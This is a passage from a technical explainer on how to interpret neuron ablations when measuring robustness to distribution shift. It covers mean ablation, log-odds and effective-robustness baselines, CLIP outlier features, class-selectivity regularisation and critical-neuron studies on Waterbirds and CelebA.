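| 1.25, the mean of an equal mixture | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Each set's own mean | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

On the shifted images, zeroing the neuron lowers the margin by 0.5, so the neuron seems helpful. Writing in the original mean raises the margin by 1.5, so the neuron's response to the shift seems harmful. Writing in the shifted mean leaves the average margin as it was, so the neuron seems irrelevant. All three results are correct, but they answer different questions:

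- **The original mean** tests what would happen if the neuron responded to shifted images as it typically does to original ones. This is closer to a repair than to a removal.
- **The shifted mean** tests whether the network uses the differences that the neuron registers among shifted images. Accuracy can still fall on individual images even though the average margin doesn't change.
- **The mixture mean** tests what would happen if the neuron no longer indicated whether an image was shifted. The answer depends on the proportions. With 95% original images, the mean would be 1.925 instead of 1.25.

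Replacing the neuron's activation with the same constant on both datasets removes the difference in its average activation between them, while using each dataset's own mean preserves that difference. A researcher who recomputes the mean for each dataset would therefore miss that this neuron accounts for the whole drop in the average margin. Using a single mean would reveal this, but not whether the network also relies on the neuron to distinguish one shifted image from another.

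Resampling raises the same questions, and it can give a different answer from mean ablation even when both use the same images. Suppose a later unit responds only when $h$ is above 1, and $h$ is close to 2.0 on original images and 0.5 on shifted ones. In an equal mixture of the two, the mean of 1.25 activates the unit every time, but resampled values activate it only half the time. Mean ablation therefore uses a value that the neuron doesn't take on either kind of image. Peak ablation avoids this, but its replacement value would jump from about 2.0 to about 0.5 once shifted images became the majority.

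Checks for unnatural activity also depend on which images set the neuron's normal range. Suppose the range is 1.7 to 2.3 on original images, but a value of 0.5 is ordinary on shifted ones. Limiting the neuron to the original range would raise that value from 0.5 to 1.7, which would undo part of the shift's effect.

The size of the reference set can also matter. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* notes that if only one prompt in a dataset is long enough to reach a certain token position, the mean at that position is that prompt's own value. Replacing the value with the mean then removes nothing. An average over a very small group of shifted images has a milder form of the same problem.

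Kousar and Zia measured the effect of the reference data when they enlarged MambaVision-T's input images from 224 to 384 pixels. When they recomputed the means at the new size, ablating a block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.23 points more than the shuffled change did. With the old means, the difference was about zero. They concluded that the mismatched means had hidden the effect of the blocks' content, and advise recomputing the means whenever the input distribution changes.

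However, their own experiments on corrupted images used means from clean images. Under random noise, ablating one early block caused a loss 4.1 points larger than the shuffled change did, while ablating another block caused a loss 4.0 points smaller. Each ablation also moved the block's output towards its clean average, so these figures combine the loss of the block's information with a partial reversal of the shift.

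## What it means for a neuron to cause robustness

Even with a suitable replacement value, an experimenter who removes neurons and tests the network on two datasets still has to turn two losses into one statement about robustness. Suppose removing a set of neurons $N$ costs $D_S$ points of accuracy on the original data and $D_T$ points on the shifted data. The simplest robustness effect is

$$D_T - D_S .$$

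A positive value means that removing $N$ hurt performance more on the shifted data, which makes $N$ look like a source of robustness. For the twenty bird channels at the start, both losses were ten points, so the effect was zero.

### Why percentage points mislead

If a network classifies 95% of original images and 60% of shifted images correctly, many more of the shifted images are usually close to the border between a right and a wrong answer. The general damage from removing neurons therefore tends to lower accuracy by more percentage points on the shifted images, whatever those neurons do.

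The log-odds of an accuracy $a$ make this easier to see:

$$\mathrm{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

A model with 95% accuracy on the original distribution and 60% on the shifted one has log-odds of 2.94 and 0.41. If removing a neuron subtracts 0.3 from both, the accuracies fall to 93.4% and 52.6%. These are drops of 1.6 and 7.4 points, so damage that is uniform in log-odds looks like a large loss of robustness when measured in accuracy.

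The opposite mistake is also possible. Removing the bird channels tripled the error rate on ordinary backgrounds, from 5% to 15%, but raised it by two fifths on unusual ones, from 25% to 35%. The log-odds of a correct answer fell by 1.21 on ordinary backgrounds and by 0.48 on unusual ones, so by this measure the channels mattered more on ordinary backgrounds.

### Log-odds and margins

One remedy is to measure the two losses in log-odds instead of points before subtracting them. The difference is then 0 for the uniform damage and −0.73 for the bird channels. This works if general damage lowers both log-odds by the same amount, which depends on how the margins are distributed.

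Suppose the margins on a dataset follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Accuracy is then $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a neuron adds 0.2 to the margin of every image, removing it changes the accuracy to $\Phi((m-0.2)/\sigma)$. Here are the results for one original dataset and two possible shifted ones:

| Dataset | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points | Loss in log-odds |
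|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.645 | 1 | 95% | 92.6% | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| Shifted, same spread | 0.253 | 1 | 60% | 52.1% | 7.9 | 0.32 |
| Shifted, wider spread | 0.507 | 2 | 60% | 56.1% | 3.9 | 0.16 |

The neuron does exactly the same thing to every image in all three rows, but it seems to support robustness if we measure in points and to reduce it if we measure in log-odds. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses the probit, the inverse of $\Phi$, which gives equal losses of 0.2 in the first two rows but only 0.1 in the last.

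Log-odds are also a poor measure when accuracy is near chance or near perfect. A two-class network that has lost all useful information still gets about half its answers right, so further damage leaves its log-odds near 0. On a group of 56 images, one error gives log-odds of about 4.0, while no errors gives infinite log-odds.

Measuring the change in each image's margin avoids these problems and would correctly give 0.2 everywhere in the table. But margins have no fixed scale. If the network's scores are half as large on shifted images, a loss of 0.2 matters twice as much there. An average margin can also fall because the network has become less confident about images it still classifies correctly. A researcher should therefore report margins alongside accuracy.

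### Effective robustness

None of these measures accounts for how other networks behave under the same shift. Taori and colleagues do so by fitting a baseline to many models. In their motivating example, one classifier scores 80% on the original test set and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

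Effective robustness is the accuracy on shifted data beyond what the accuracy on original data predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_T(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_S(f)), \qquad \mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b .$$

The slope $w$ and intercept $b$ come from fitting a line, on the log-odds scale, to standard models without robustness training. A model on the line has an effective robustness of 0.

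Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fitted such a line to accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on five natural shifts, and obtained $w = 0.76$ and $b = -1.49$. CLIP is a method that trains an image network and a text network together on pictures and their captions. The resulting model can classify an image "zero-shot", without training on the labelled classes, by finding the class name whose text vector best matches the image's vector. Applying the fitted line to three versions of one design, ViT-B/16, gives:

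| Version | ImageNet | Shifted sets | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, zero-shot | 68% | 60% | 29% | 31 points |
| The same model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 81% | 55% | 40% | 15 points |
| Trained only on ImageNet | 80% | 41% | 39% | 2 points |

For an ablation, the natural quantity is the change in $\rho$. The uniform damage described earlier lowers accuracy from 95% to 93.4% on the original data and from 60% to 52.6% on the shifted data. The line predicts a fall of 5.2 points on the shifted data, but the actual fall is 7.4, so effective robustness drops by 2.2 points. The log-odds measure gave zero for the same ablation. The two measures disagree because the line's slope is below 1. Among trained models, a loss of 0.3 in original log-odds goes with a loss of only about 0.23 in shifted log-odds, so an ablation that lowers both by 0.3 does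 more harm under the shift than the line predicts.

Intact trained models may not be the right comparison for a network with neurons deleted. Miller and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models and found that changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy, not away from it. Deleting neurons from a finished network is a different kind of change, so a better baseline would be the same network with random neurons removed.

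Effective robustness can also rise when a network gets worse. Suppose an ablation lowers the last model in the table from 80% to 70% on ImageNet and from 41% to 38% on the shifted sets. The line now predicts 30%, so effective robustness rises from 2 to 8 points even though the network makes more mistakes on both. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy, which is −3 points here. They found this pattern on a test of small changes between video frames, where adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness and −8.5 points of relative robustness.

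### When the baseline itself is wrong

The baseline depends on which test set counts as "original". *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. It tested both on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. Predicting ImageNet-V2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy made the YFCC models seem more robust, but predicting it from accuracy on YFCC images made the ImageNet models seem more robust.

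Shi and colleagues therefore fit a plane that predicts shifted accuracy from both original accuracies. CLIP's advantage shrinks under this measure. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set for the CIFAR-10 classes, the effective robustness of ImageNet-trained models fell from 3.9 points to 0.6. A claim that some neurons explain CLIP's robustness therefore depends partly on using ImageNet as the reference point.

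Sometimes no line usefully relates accuracy before a shift to accuracy after it. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a new hospital. Networks with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on the new one. The relationship can also be curved or negative when there are spurious features, which are often the reason for studying neurons. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped relationship. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports a negative one for handwritten digits whose colour usually matches the label, when the network fits wrong labels in its training data. Stopping training earlier restored the positive relationship. A linear baseline fitted to ImageNet models therefore can't be relied on for a Waterbirds classifier.

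An average over the shifted data can also hide opposite trends in different subsets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for subsets of shifted examples on which models with higher accuracy on the original data do worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between original and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. They chose the subsets using some models and tested them on others. Selecting the most often misclassified images produced only weak correlations, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. Removing a neuron could likewise raise accuracy on one such subset and lower it on the rest, with little effect on the average.

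### Four roles a neuron can play

"This neuron is responsible for robustness" can describe four different situations.

An **indicator** is a neuron that appears in robust models but not in fragile ones, though changing it need not affect robustness. A **difficulty neuron** helps equally on all images, and removing it lowers accuracy more on shifted data only because more of those images are borderline. A **lever** is a neuron that alters robustness when it alone is changed. A **mediator** is a neuron through which training makes a model robust.

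| Role | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The neuron's behaviour goes with robustness across many models | Robust models without it, or fragile models with it |
| Difficulty neuron | Removal does as much harm on original images with equally small margins | A larger effect on shifted images even after matching margins |
| Lever | Changing the neuron moves shifted performance further than general damage or improvement would | The same result from changing random neurons, or from any change of the same size |
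| Mediator | Undoing what training did to the neuron removes part of the gain in robustness | The full gain remains |

The normal-distribution example shows how matching works. Removing the neuron that adds 0.2 to every margin turns right answers into wrong ones on exactly those images whose margin was between 0 and 0.2. These make up 2.4% of the original images and 7.9% of the shifted images in the case with equal spreads. Comparing images with similar margins removes the apparent robustness effect, because every answer in that range becomes wrong in both datasets.

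Mediation needs a comparison between two ways of training. Let $R(a, m)$ be the robustness of a network trained with method $a$ when the neuron behaves as it does under method $m$. If 1 is the method that improves robustness and 0 is ordinary training, the total gain and the part that passes through the neuron are

$$R(1,1) - R(0,0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R(1,1) - R(1,0).$$

Suppose effective robustness is 20 points with the better method and 5 with ordinary training. If giving a neuron in the better network the values it would have had under ordinary training lowers effective robustness to 14, that neuron accounts for 6 of the 15 points gained from the better method. This is hard to test in practice because two separately trained networks usually have no matching neurons. Matching is easier when one network is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

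A mediator found this way is also a lever in the network where the experimenter tested it, but not every lever is a mediator. For example, silencing a background channel might make a bird classifier more robust even if no known training method works by silencing that channel. Redundancy can hide both roles, since other neurons may compensate when the experimenter changes only one.

### CLIP's outlier features as an indicator

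Crabbé and colleagues looked for properties that distinguish robust image networks from fragile ones. They compared 39 models: 16 robust CLIP models, the same 16 after fine-tuning on ImageNet, three CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet pictures, and four ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet. The last two groups showed no effective robustness.

The unit in this study is a coordinate of the vector that the image network outputs, not a hidden unit. In many of the robust models, a few coordinates were far larger than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues call these outlier features and detect them with the kurtosis of the vector $h$, averaged over the ImageNet test images:

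$$\text{Kurtosis}(h) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's $d$ coordinates. Values drawn from a normal distribution give about 3. A vector of 100 coordinates in which one is 10 and the others are 0 gives 98, because the fourth power magnifies a single large value.

The kurtosis was about 3 in all seven fragile models and well above 3 in many of the robust ones, for both convolutional networks and transformers. Crabbé and colleagues conclude that outlier features indicate robustness to shifts around ImageNet. This would be a useful indicator because anyone can compute it without shifted images.

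The link between outlier features and robustness holds in one direction only, since fine-tuning on ImageNet largely removed the outliers but left much of the robustness. Crabbé and colleagues also tested CoCa, another family of image-text models. Fine-tuning the smaller CoCa model lowered its kurtosis from 12.0 to 3.6, but its effective robustness fell only from 24 points to 14. Outlier features therefore can't be necessary for robustness in general. With only seven fragile models, all trained on ImageNet pictures, the researchers can't separate the effect of the outliers from the effect of the training data.

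Crabbé and colleagues suggest that large, diverse training datasets cause both the outliers and the robustness. Earlier work had traced CLIP's robustness to its training data, because the robustness disappears when the training images come from ImageNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that the effect of the data depends on the shift. Training CLIP on different selections of images changed its effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions), but barely changed it on more natural shifts.

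If the data cause both the outliers and the robustness, removing the outliers could leave robustness unchanged. Even a very large coordinate can have no influence on CLIP's prediction. CLIP scores each class by taking the dot product of the image vector, scaled to length 1, and that class's text vector. If all the text vectors have the same value at the outlier coordinate, it adds the same amount to every class's score. Removing it would rescale the remaining scores but could not change which class scores highest.

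### Two tests that come close

Crabbé and colleagues report two further experiments that may look like evidence of a cause. In one, they mixed the weights of each original CLIP model with those of its fine-tuned copy in varying proportions:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} .$$

Kurtosis and effective robustness followed similar trends as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. But the mixing changes every weight in the network, so it cannot isolate the effect of the outliers. The number of visual concepts the output represents, such as "polka dotted" or "staircase", followed the same trend, yet Crabbé and colleagues reject it as an indicator of robustness because some fragile CLIP models also represent many concepts. A similar trend along this path is therefore weak evidence that a measure indicates robustness, let alone causes it.

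In the other experiment, described in their Appendix G, they decomposed the matrix of text vectors into separate directions, each with a weight that gives its influence on the class scores, and removed the directions with the smallest weights first. They could remove about 80% of the directions without much change in accuracy or effective robustness, which leaves roughly the top 100 in a model with 512.

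Crabbé and colleagues showed that the top 20% of directions are sufficient for classification, including on shifted images. This doesn't show that those directions are specifically responsible for robustness, because the fragile models also kept their accuracy after losing 80% of their directions. Even if it did, the result wouldn't identify a single neuron, because the directions are mixtures of coordinates. Most importantly, they never removed the outlier features while leaving the rest in place.

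No published experiment seems to do this and then measure robustness. The closest is *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), which studies a related phenomenon in OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, where a few positions in the image grid acquire extremely large activation vectors. The study identifies a small set of "register neurons", copies their highest activation to an added position outside the image, and sets their activations elsewhere to zero. The large vectors then move to the added position. Intervening on random neurons does not move the large vectors, even when those neurons are given the register neurons' high activations.

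Intervening on the register neurons can therefore change where these outliers occur. This is not yet evidence about robustness, and outlying positions are different from outlying coordinates of the final vector. The intervention could still be a good starting point, because an experimenter could apply it and then test the model on ImageNet-Sketch.

Newer indicators have the same limitation. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) links images with similar activations in a graph, and finds that two properties of the graph's shape correlate with shifted accuracy across a network's training checkpoints. But Miller and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks stay on the line throughout training. Anything that improves steadily as the network learns will therefore correlate with shifted accuracy, even if effective robustness stays at zero.

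### Changing selectivity during training

Leavitt and Morcos made the most direct intervention on a neuron-level property by changing class selectivity while networks were learning. They point out that ablation can only measure the effect of removing a neuron from a network that learned to rely on it, so it can't establish whether the network needed selective neurons to begin with.

They trained networks to minimise

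$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c\log\hat y_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI} .$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_c$ is the predicted probability. The second contains $\mu_{SI}$, the selectivity averaged over the channels of each layer and then over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. The main experiments used 20 ResNet-18 networks for each value of $\alpha$, trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

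In a follow-up, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested such networks on three kinds of altered or unusual images:

| Test images | Effect of lowering selectivity |
|---|---|
| Common corruptions such as noise and blur | Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 17.0% at $\alpha = -2$ |
| Adversarial perturbations | Accuracy fell, clearly so for stronger perturbations |
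| ImageNet-A, unmodified photographs that networks tend to get wrong | Little or no change |

The gain appeared for all 15 types of image corruption. A shorter workshop version, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, reports that the largest gain was about 4 points.

Lower selectivity also improved accuracy on ordinary test images, so the gain on corrupted images could reflect a better network overall. However, accuracy on corrupted images rose more in log-odds, by 0.27 (from 13.5% to 17.0%), compared with at most 0.08 on ordinary images (from 51.6% to 53.6%). Leavitt and Morcos instead divided corrupted accuracy by ordinary accuracy and also found an improvement. They warn that this ratio can make highly selective networks look more robust than they are, because their ordinary accuracy is already close to chance.

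Selectivity has opposite effects on robustness to corruptions and to adversarial perturbations, and no clear effect on robustness to ImageNet-A. Whether selectivity reduces robustness therefore depends on how the inputs change. Taori and colleagues similarly found, across 204 ImageNet models, that robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best.

### A cause that belongs to no single neuron

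The intervention changed average selectivity across the whole network, so its effect does not have to come from any particular neuron. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network's evidence for "waterbird" is an average over channels, and image noise adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each one. If the network uses a single channel, the evidence has an error of 0.5. If it averages 100 equally informative channels, the error is

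$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.05 .$$

Spreading the evidence across 100 channels makes the network ten times less sensitive to the noise, but removing one channel and averaging the other 99 raises the error only to 0.0503. The robustness comes from spreading the evidence across many channels, and each channel's own contribution is negligible.

In the same model, spreading need not help against an adversary. If an attacker can push all 100 channels in the same direction by 0.5, their average moves by 0.5, as much as a single channel would. The low-selectivity networks even became more vulnerable. Leavitt and Morcos found that a small change to the input had a larger effect on these networks' output, and that the networks' units responded to such changes more consistently. They suggest that this gives an attacker more to exploit.

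### What else the penalty changes

Leavitt and Morcos set $\alpha$ themselves and trained many networks at each value, so they have good evidence that the penalty caused the change in robustness. This evidence does not establish that selectivity caused the change, because the penalty acts on every weight below the output layer and can also alter other properties.

A network trained with the penalty could rotate its activations so that no single channel is selective but a combination of channels still is. Leavitt and Morcos checked this with canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of activations while ignoring rotations and other invertible linear changes. Networks trained with and without the penalty differed more from each other than networks trained with the same penalty did, so rotation alone can't explain the drop in selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the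 most selective combinations of channels and found that these too became less selective, except in the last layers.

Adding a constant to a channel's activations can also lower its selectivity without changing the classification. A channel that averages 1 on waterbirds and 0.25 on landbirds has a selectivity of 0.6. If the network adds 1 to the channel on every image, the averages become 2 and 1.25 and the selectivity falls to 0.23, but the next layer can subtract the constant again. Added constants don't affect canonical correlation analysis, so the networks must have changed in other ways too. But some of the measured drop in selectivity could still come from added constants.

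In low-selectivity networks, activations in the early layers also varied along more dimensions, and the output became more sensitive to small changes in the input. Leavitt and Morcos treat these changes as part of the explanation for how selectivity affects robustness, but they could equally be separate effects of the penalty that influence robustness on their own. To tell the difference, an experimenter would have to change selectivity while holding the number of dimensions fixed, or the reverse.

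Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether training for robustness changes selectivity. Training with AugMix, which mixes randomly altered versions of each image, lowered selectivity about as much as a weak penalty on selectivity did ($\alpha$ between −0.1 and −0.2). Training on adversarial images raised it. They conclude that selectivity and robustness each affect the other.

The evidence does not show that either method improves robustness by lowering selectivity. Both change the training images, which could affect selectivity and robustness separately, just as diverse data may produce both outliers and robustness in CLIP. One could test this by training a network with AugMix while using a positive $\alpha$ to keep selectivity at its usual level. If the gain on corrupted images remained, AugMix would not need lower selectivity to produce it.

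## Studies that named neurons as causes of failure under shift

You et al. make the most detailed published case that a few neurons cause failure under shift. They argue that a classifier trained on Waterbirds uses the whole network to learn the common pairings of bird and background, but memorises the rare pairings with a few "critical neurons". Memorising a training image doesn't help to classify a new one, which would explain why such classifiers often misclassify waterbirds on land at test time.

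### Zeroing one to three channels

You et al. trained a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network) and ranked its channels by two scores. The magnitude score is the length of a channel's weight vector. The gradient score is the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights, so it is high when small changes to the weights would change the loss a lot. They set the top one, two or three channels to zero and measured how much each group's accuracy changed on the training images, because memorisation concerns images the network has already seen.

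Zeroing the two channels with the largest gradients moved one minority group by 11.96 points. No majority group moved by more than 2.15 points, even with three channels gone. These were the starting accuracies:

| Group | Training images | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 97.34% | 96.98% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 47.83% | 35.68% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.64% | 56.98% |
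| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 97.63% | 96.26% |

The paper does not give the group sizes, but its percentages match those of the standard training set, since 47.83% is 88 out of 184 and 69.64% is 39 out of 56. The 11.96 points therefore correspond to 22 landbirds on water. With channels chosen by magnitude score, the largest change among waterbirds on land was 10.72 points, or six images.

Such exact fractions also suggest that these experiments used a single trained network, since an average over several networks would rarely produce them. The paper mentions averaging over ten random seeds, but this may refer to the random numbers in some of the later tests. Six images in one network are weak evidence about how networks store rare examples.

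The paper's gradient formula selects channels separately for each group, so the 11.96 and 2.15 points come from zeroing different channels. These results therefore can't show that any one channel matters to a minority group but not to a majority group. The implementation notes describe a different procedure, in which gradients are computed on 128 of the 256 worst-predicted images. The magnitude score avoids this uncertainty because it selects the same channels for every group.

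### The same changes in log-odds

The minority groups start near 48% and 70%, where general damage causes a larger percentage-point drop than it does near 97%. The table gives the changes after zeroing the channels with the largest weights. The figures in brackets are the same changes in log-odds, assuming every change was a fall.

| Channels zeroed | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
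|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (0.33) | 4.90 (0.20) | 3.57 (0.16) | 0.38 (0.15) |
| 2 | 0.57 (0.20) | 3.07 (0.12) | 7.15 (0.32) | 0.18 (0.08) |
| 3 | 0.94 (0.31) | 1.63 (0.07) | 10.72 (0.47) | 0.28 (0.11) |
| 5 | 3.70 (0.91) | 20.72 (0.90) | 4.55 (0.21) | 1.26 (0.44) |
| 10 | 4.06 (0.97) | 20.01 (0.87) | 9.07 (0.40) | 1.42 (0.48) |

Both minority groups changed more than both majority groups in every row when measured in percentage points, but in log-odds the largest group, landbirds on land, changed the most in three of the five rows. The order also reverses for the gradient score's headline figures, where the minority group's change of 11.96 points is 0.49 in log-odds and a majority group's change of 2.15 points is at least 0.61.

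Log-odds can also mislead, so this doesn't prove that the majority groups were affected more. But the claim that critical neurons barely affect the majority depends on measuring the effect in percentage points.

### Threshold shift or general damage

A two-class network can lose accuracy on one class because its decision threshold has moved. If zeroing a channel pushes every image's score towards "waterbird", both landbird groups lose accuracy and both waterbird groups gain it, whether or not the network memorised anything. The row for five channels fits this pattern, since the two landbird groups changed by almost the same amount in log-odds. You et al. describe the changes as drops, but their formula takes absolute values, so the published figures do not show whether the waterbird groups gained accuracy.

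They give signed values for two other interventions on the same kinds of channel, replacing the weights with small random numbers and adding small random numbers to them. Both minority groups lost accuracy in all twelve combinations of intervention, score and number of channels. For the gradient score, this could still be a threshold effect, because different channels may have moved the threshold in opposite directions for the two groups. For the magnitude score, changing the same channels lowered accuracy in both groups, which a single threshold shift cannot do. The results are averages over several random draws, which could hide shifts in both directions, but a moving threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

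General damage fits the signed values well. Replacing the three channels with the largest weights lowered accuracy in all four groups:

| Group | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | −2.63 | −0.71 |
| Landbird on water | −10.03 | −0.41 |
| Waterbird on land | −3.54 | −0.16 |
| Waterbird on water | −0.37 | −0.15 |

Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen channels would test for general damage, but none of the paper's fourteen supplementary tables includes this control. Without it, the results could have a simpler explanation. The network may classify rare training images correctly by only a small margin, so that almost any disturbance changes some of the classifications.

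One of the paper's experiments supports that explanation. You et al. zeroed the top three channels in one layer at a time and report that this consistently affected the minority groups more than the majority groups. They conclude that critical neurons exist in many layers, especially early ones. But if zeroing three large channels in almost any layer has the same effect, the minority images could simply be sensitive to damage anywhere in the network.

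### The evidence for memorisation

The best reply to these objections is a comparison between training and test images. If the channels store particular training images, zeroing them should harm accuracy on those images and leave new ones alone. For channels chosen by magnitude, the changes in points were:

| Channels zeroed | Landbird on water, training | Landbird on water, test | Waterbird on land, training | Waterbird on land, test |
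|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90 | 0.89 | 3.57 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 2.48 | 7.15 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 10.72 | 0.31 |

For waterbirds on land, training accuracy moved more than test accuracy, as the memorisation account predicts. Low starting accuracy can't explain this difference, because the group's test accuracy is even lower than its training accuracy. Landbirds on water don't follow the pattern, and with three channels zeroed their test accuracy moved more than their training accuracy. The argument therefore depends mainly on two, four and six training images. A small net change on test images may also hide gains and losses that cancel out.

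Another figure fits memorisation well. If the change of 11.96 points was a fall, it took training accuracy on landbirds on water down to 35.87%, almost exactly the test accuracy of 35.68%. Accuracy would end up there if the network had lost only what it memorised. However, the paper gives no test result for the channels chosen by gradient. Zeroing five channels chosen by magnitude changed training accuracy by 20.72 points. If that was also a fall, it took accuracy to 27.1%, well below the test level, and the loss of memorised images alone can't explain a drop that large.

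Random replacement and added noise are less independent tests than they look. You et al. acknowledge that replacing weights with very small random numbers approaches zeroing them. Adding noise to the channels with the largest gradients changed accuracy by less than one point in every group. Adding it to the channels with the largest weights lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land by up to 9.13 points, although the paper describes the effects of noise as much smaller than those of zeroing. None of these tests varies which channels are selected, only what is done to them.

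The result on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, makes it much less likely that the Waterbirds result was an accident of a few images. The network has to tell blond hair from other hair colours, and few of the blond people are men. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) reports 1,102 blond men in the training set. Zeroing a single channel changed training accuracy on this group by 10.24 points, or more than a hundred images, while accuracy on every other group changed by at most 4.85 points. The CelebA table still doesn't include random channels for comparison, the signs of the changes or the starting accuracies, so the objection about general damage remains.

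### Whether the fine-tuning gain needs those channels

You and colleagues also built a training method around critical neurons. It works as follows:

1. Train the network normally for 40 passes through the data.
2. At the start of each further pass, make a copy of the network with the top 0.01% of its channels set to zero.
3. Alter each image randomly in two ways, and give one version to the full network and the other to the copy.
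4. Adjust the weights so that the two outputs for one image become similar and the outputs for different images become dissimilar. At the same time, train the full network on the correct labels.

A ResNet-50 has about 26,600 channels in its convolutional layers, so 0.01% of them is two or three channels. The method raised worst-group test accuracy from 64.0% to 80.9% on Waterbirds with channels chosen by magnitude, and from 47.0% to 57.8% on CelebA with channels chosen by the gradient score. It also produced gains on both datasets with a vision transformer.

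These are large improvements, but they don't show that the chosen channels caused the original errors. The finished network keeps all its channels, and training has changed weights throughout it. Even without the zeroing, steps 3 and 4 would be a recognised training method, because the method builds on SimCLR, which trains a network by comparing two altered versions of an image. The study lacks two controls, one with random channels zeroed and one with none zeroed, with the procedure otherwise unchanged.

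The paper's variations on the method give some idea of what such experiments might find.

| Version of the method, Waterbirds with ResNet-50 | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.0% |
| Top 0.01% by magnitude | 80.9% |
| Top 0.01% by magnitude, with a different loss for the labels | 71.3% |
| Top 0.01% by magnitude, starting after 30 passes instead of 40 | 65.9% |
| Top 10% by magnitude | 73.8% |
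| Top 0.01% by gradient, full training set | 76.6% |
| Top 0.01% by gradient, minority images only | 74.5% |
| Top 0.02% by gradient, full training set | 78.5% |
| Top 0.02% by gradient, minority images only | 65.9% |

Changing the loss for the labels from squared error to cross-entropy cut the gain by more than half, even though the rule for choosing channels stayed the same. Zeroing a thousand times as many channels, chosen by magnitude, still left a gain of nearly ten points.

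In the last four rows, which are the most relevant, using minority images gave lower accuracy than using the full training set, by a small margin at 0.01% and a large one at 0.02%. If a few channels store the minority images, gradients computed on those images should be the best way to find them. The main results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, so only the larger difference deserves much attention, but neither comparison suggests that the method works by finding the channels that memorised the minority.

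The fine-tuning experiments also started from better networks than the zeroing experiments. Worst-group test accuracy was 35.7% for the network used in the zeroing experiments and 64.0% for the fine-tuning baseline. Even if the first network did have critical neurons, the fine-tuned networks may not have had similar ones.

### Core, spurious and mixed neurons

A classifier can fail on images of waterbirds on land even when its hidden layers represent the bird well, because the last layer may give too much weight to the background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested Deep Feature Reweighting, which keeps a trained ResNet-50 fixed and fits a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group.

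Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 72.9% to 92.6%, and accuracy on landbirds on water from 86.5% to 91.3%. The two majority groups lost one to four points. The hidden channels already carried enough information to classify most of the rare pairings, including in test images that the network could not have memorised. Poor accuracy on the minority groups can therefore result largely from how the last layer combines its inputs, though these results don't rule out memorisation in the network of You and colleagues.

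The new last layer gave zero weight to about 65% of its inputs on Waterbirds and to 96% on photographs of skin lesions, where the task is to detect cancer. Nearly half of the harmless lesions in the lesion training set had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them and none of the cancerous ones did, so the patch is a spurious feature.

To find out what the new layer had kept, Le and colleagues mapped where in an image individual neurons were active. They describe three types:

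- **Core neurons** respond to the lesion, even when a patch is present.
- **Spurious neurons** respond to the patch or to other irrelevant areas.
- **Mixed neurons** respond to the lesion when there is no patch, and to the patch when there is one.

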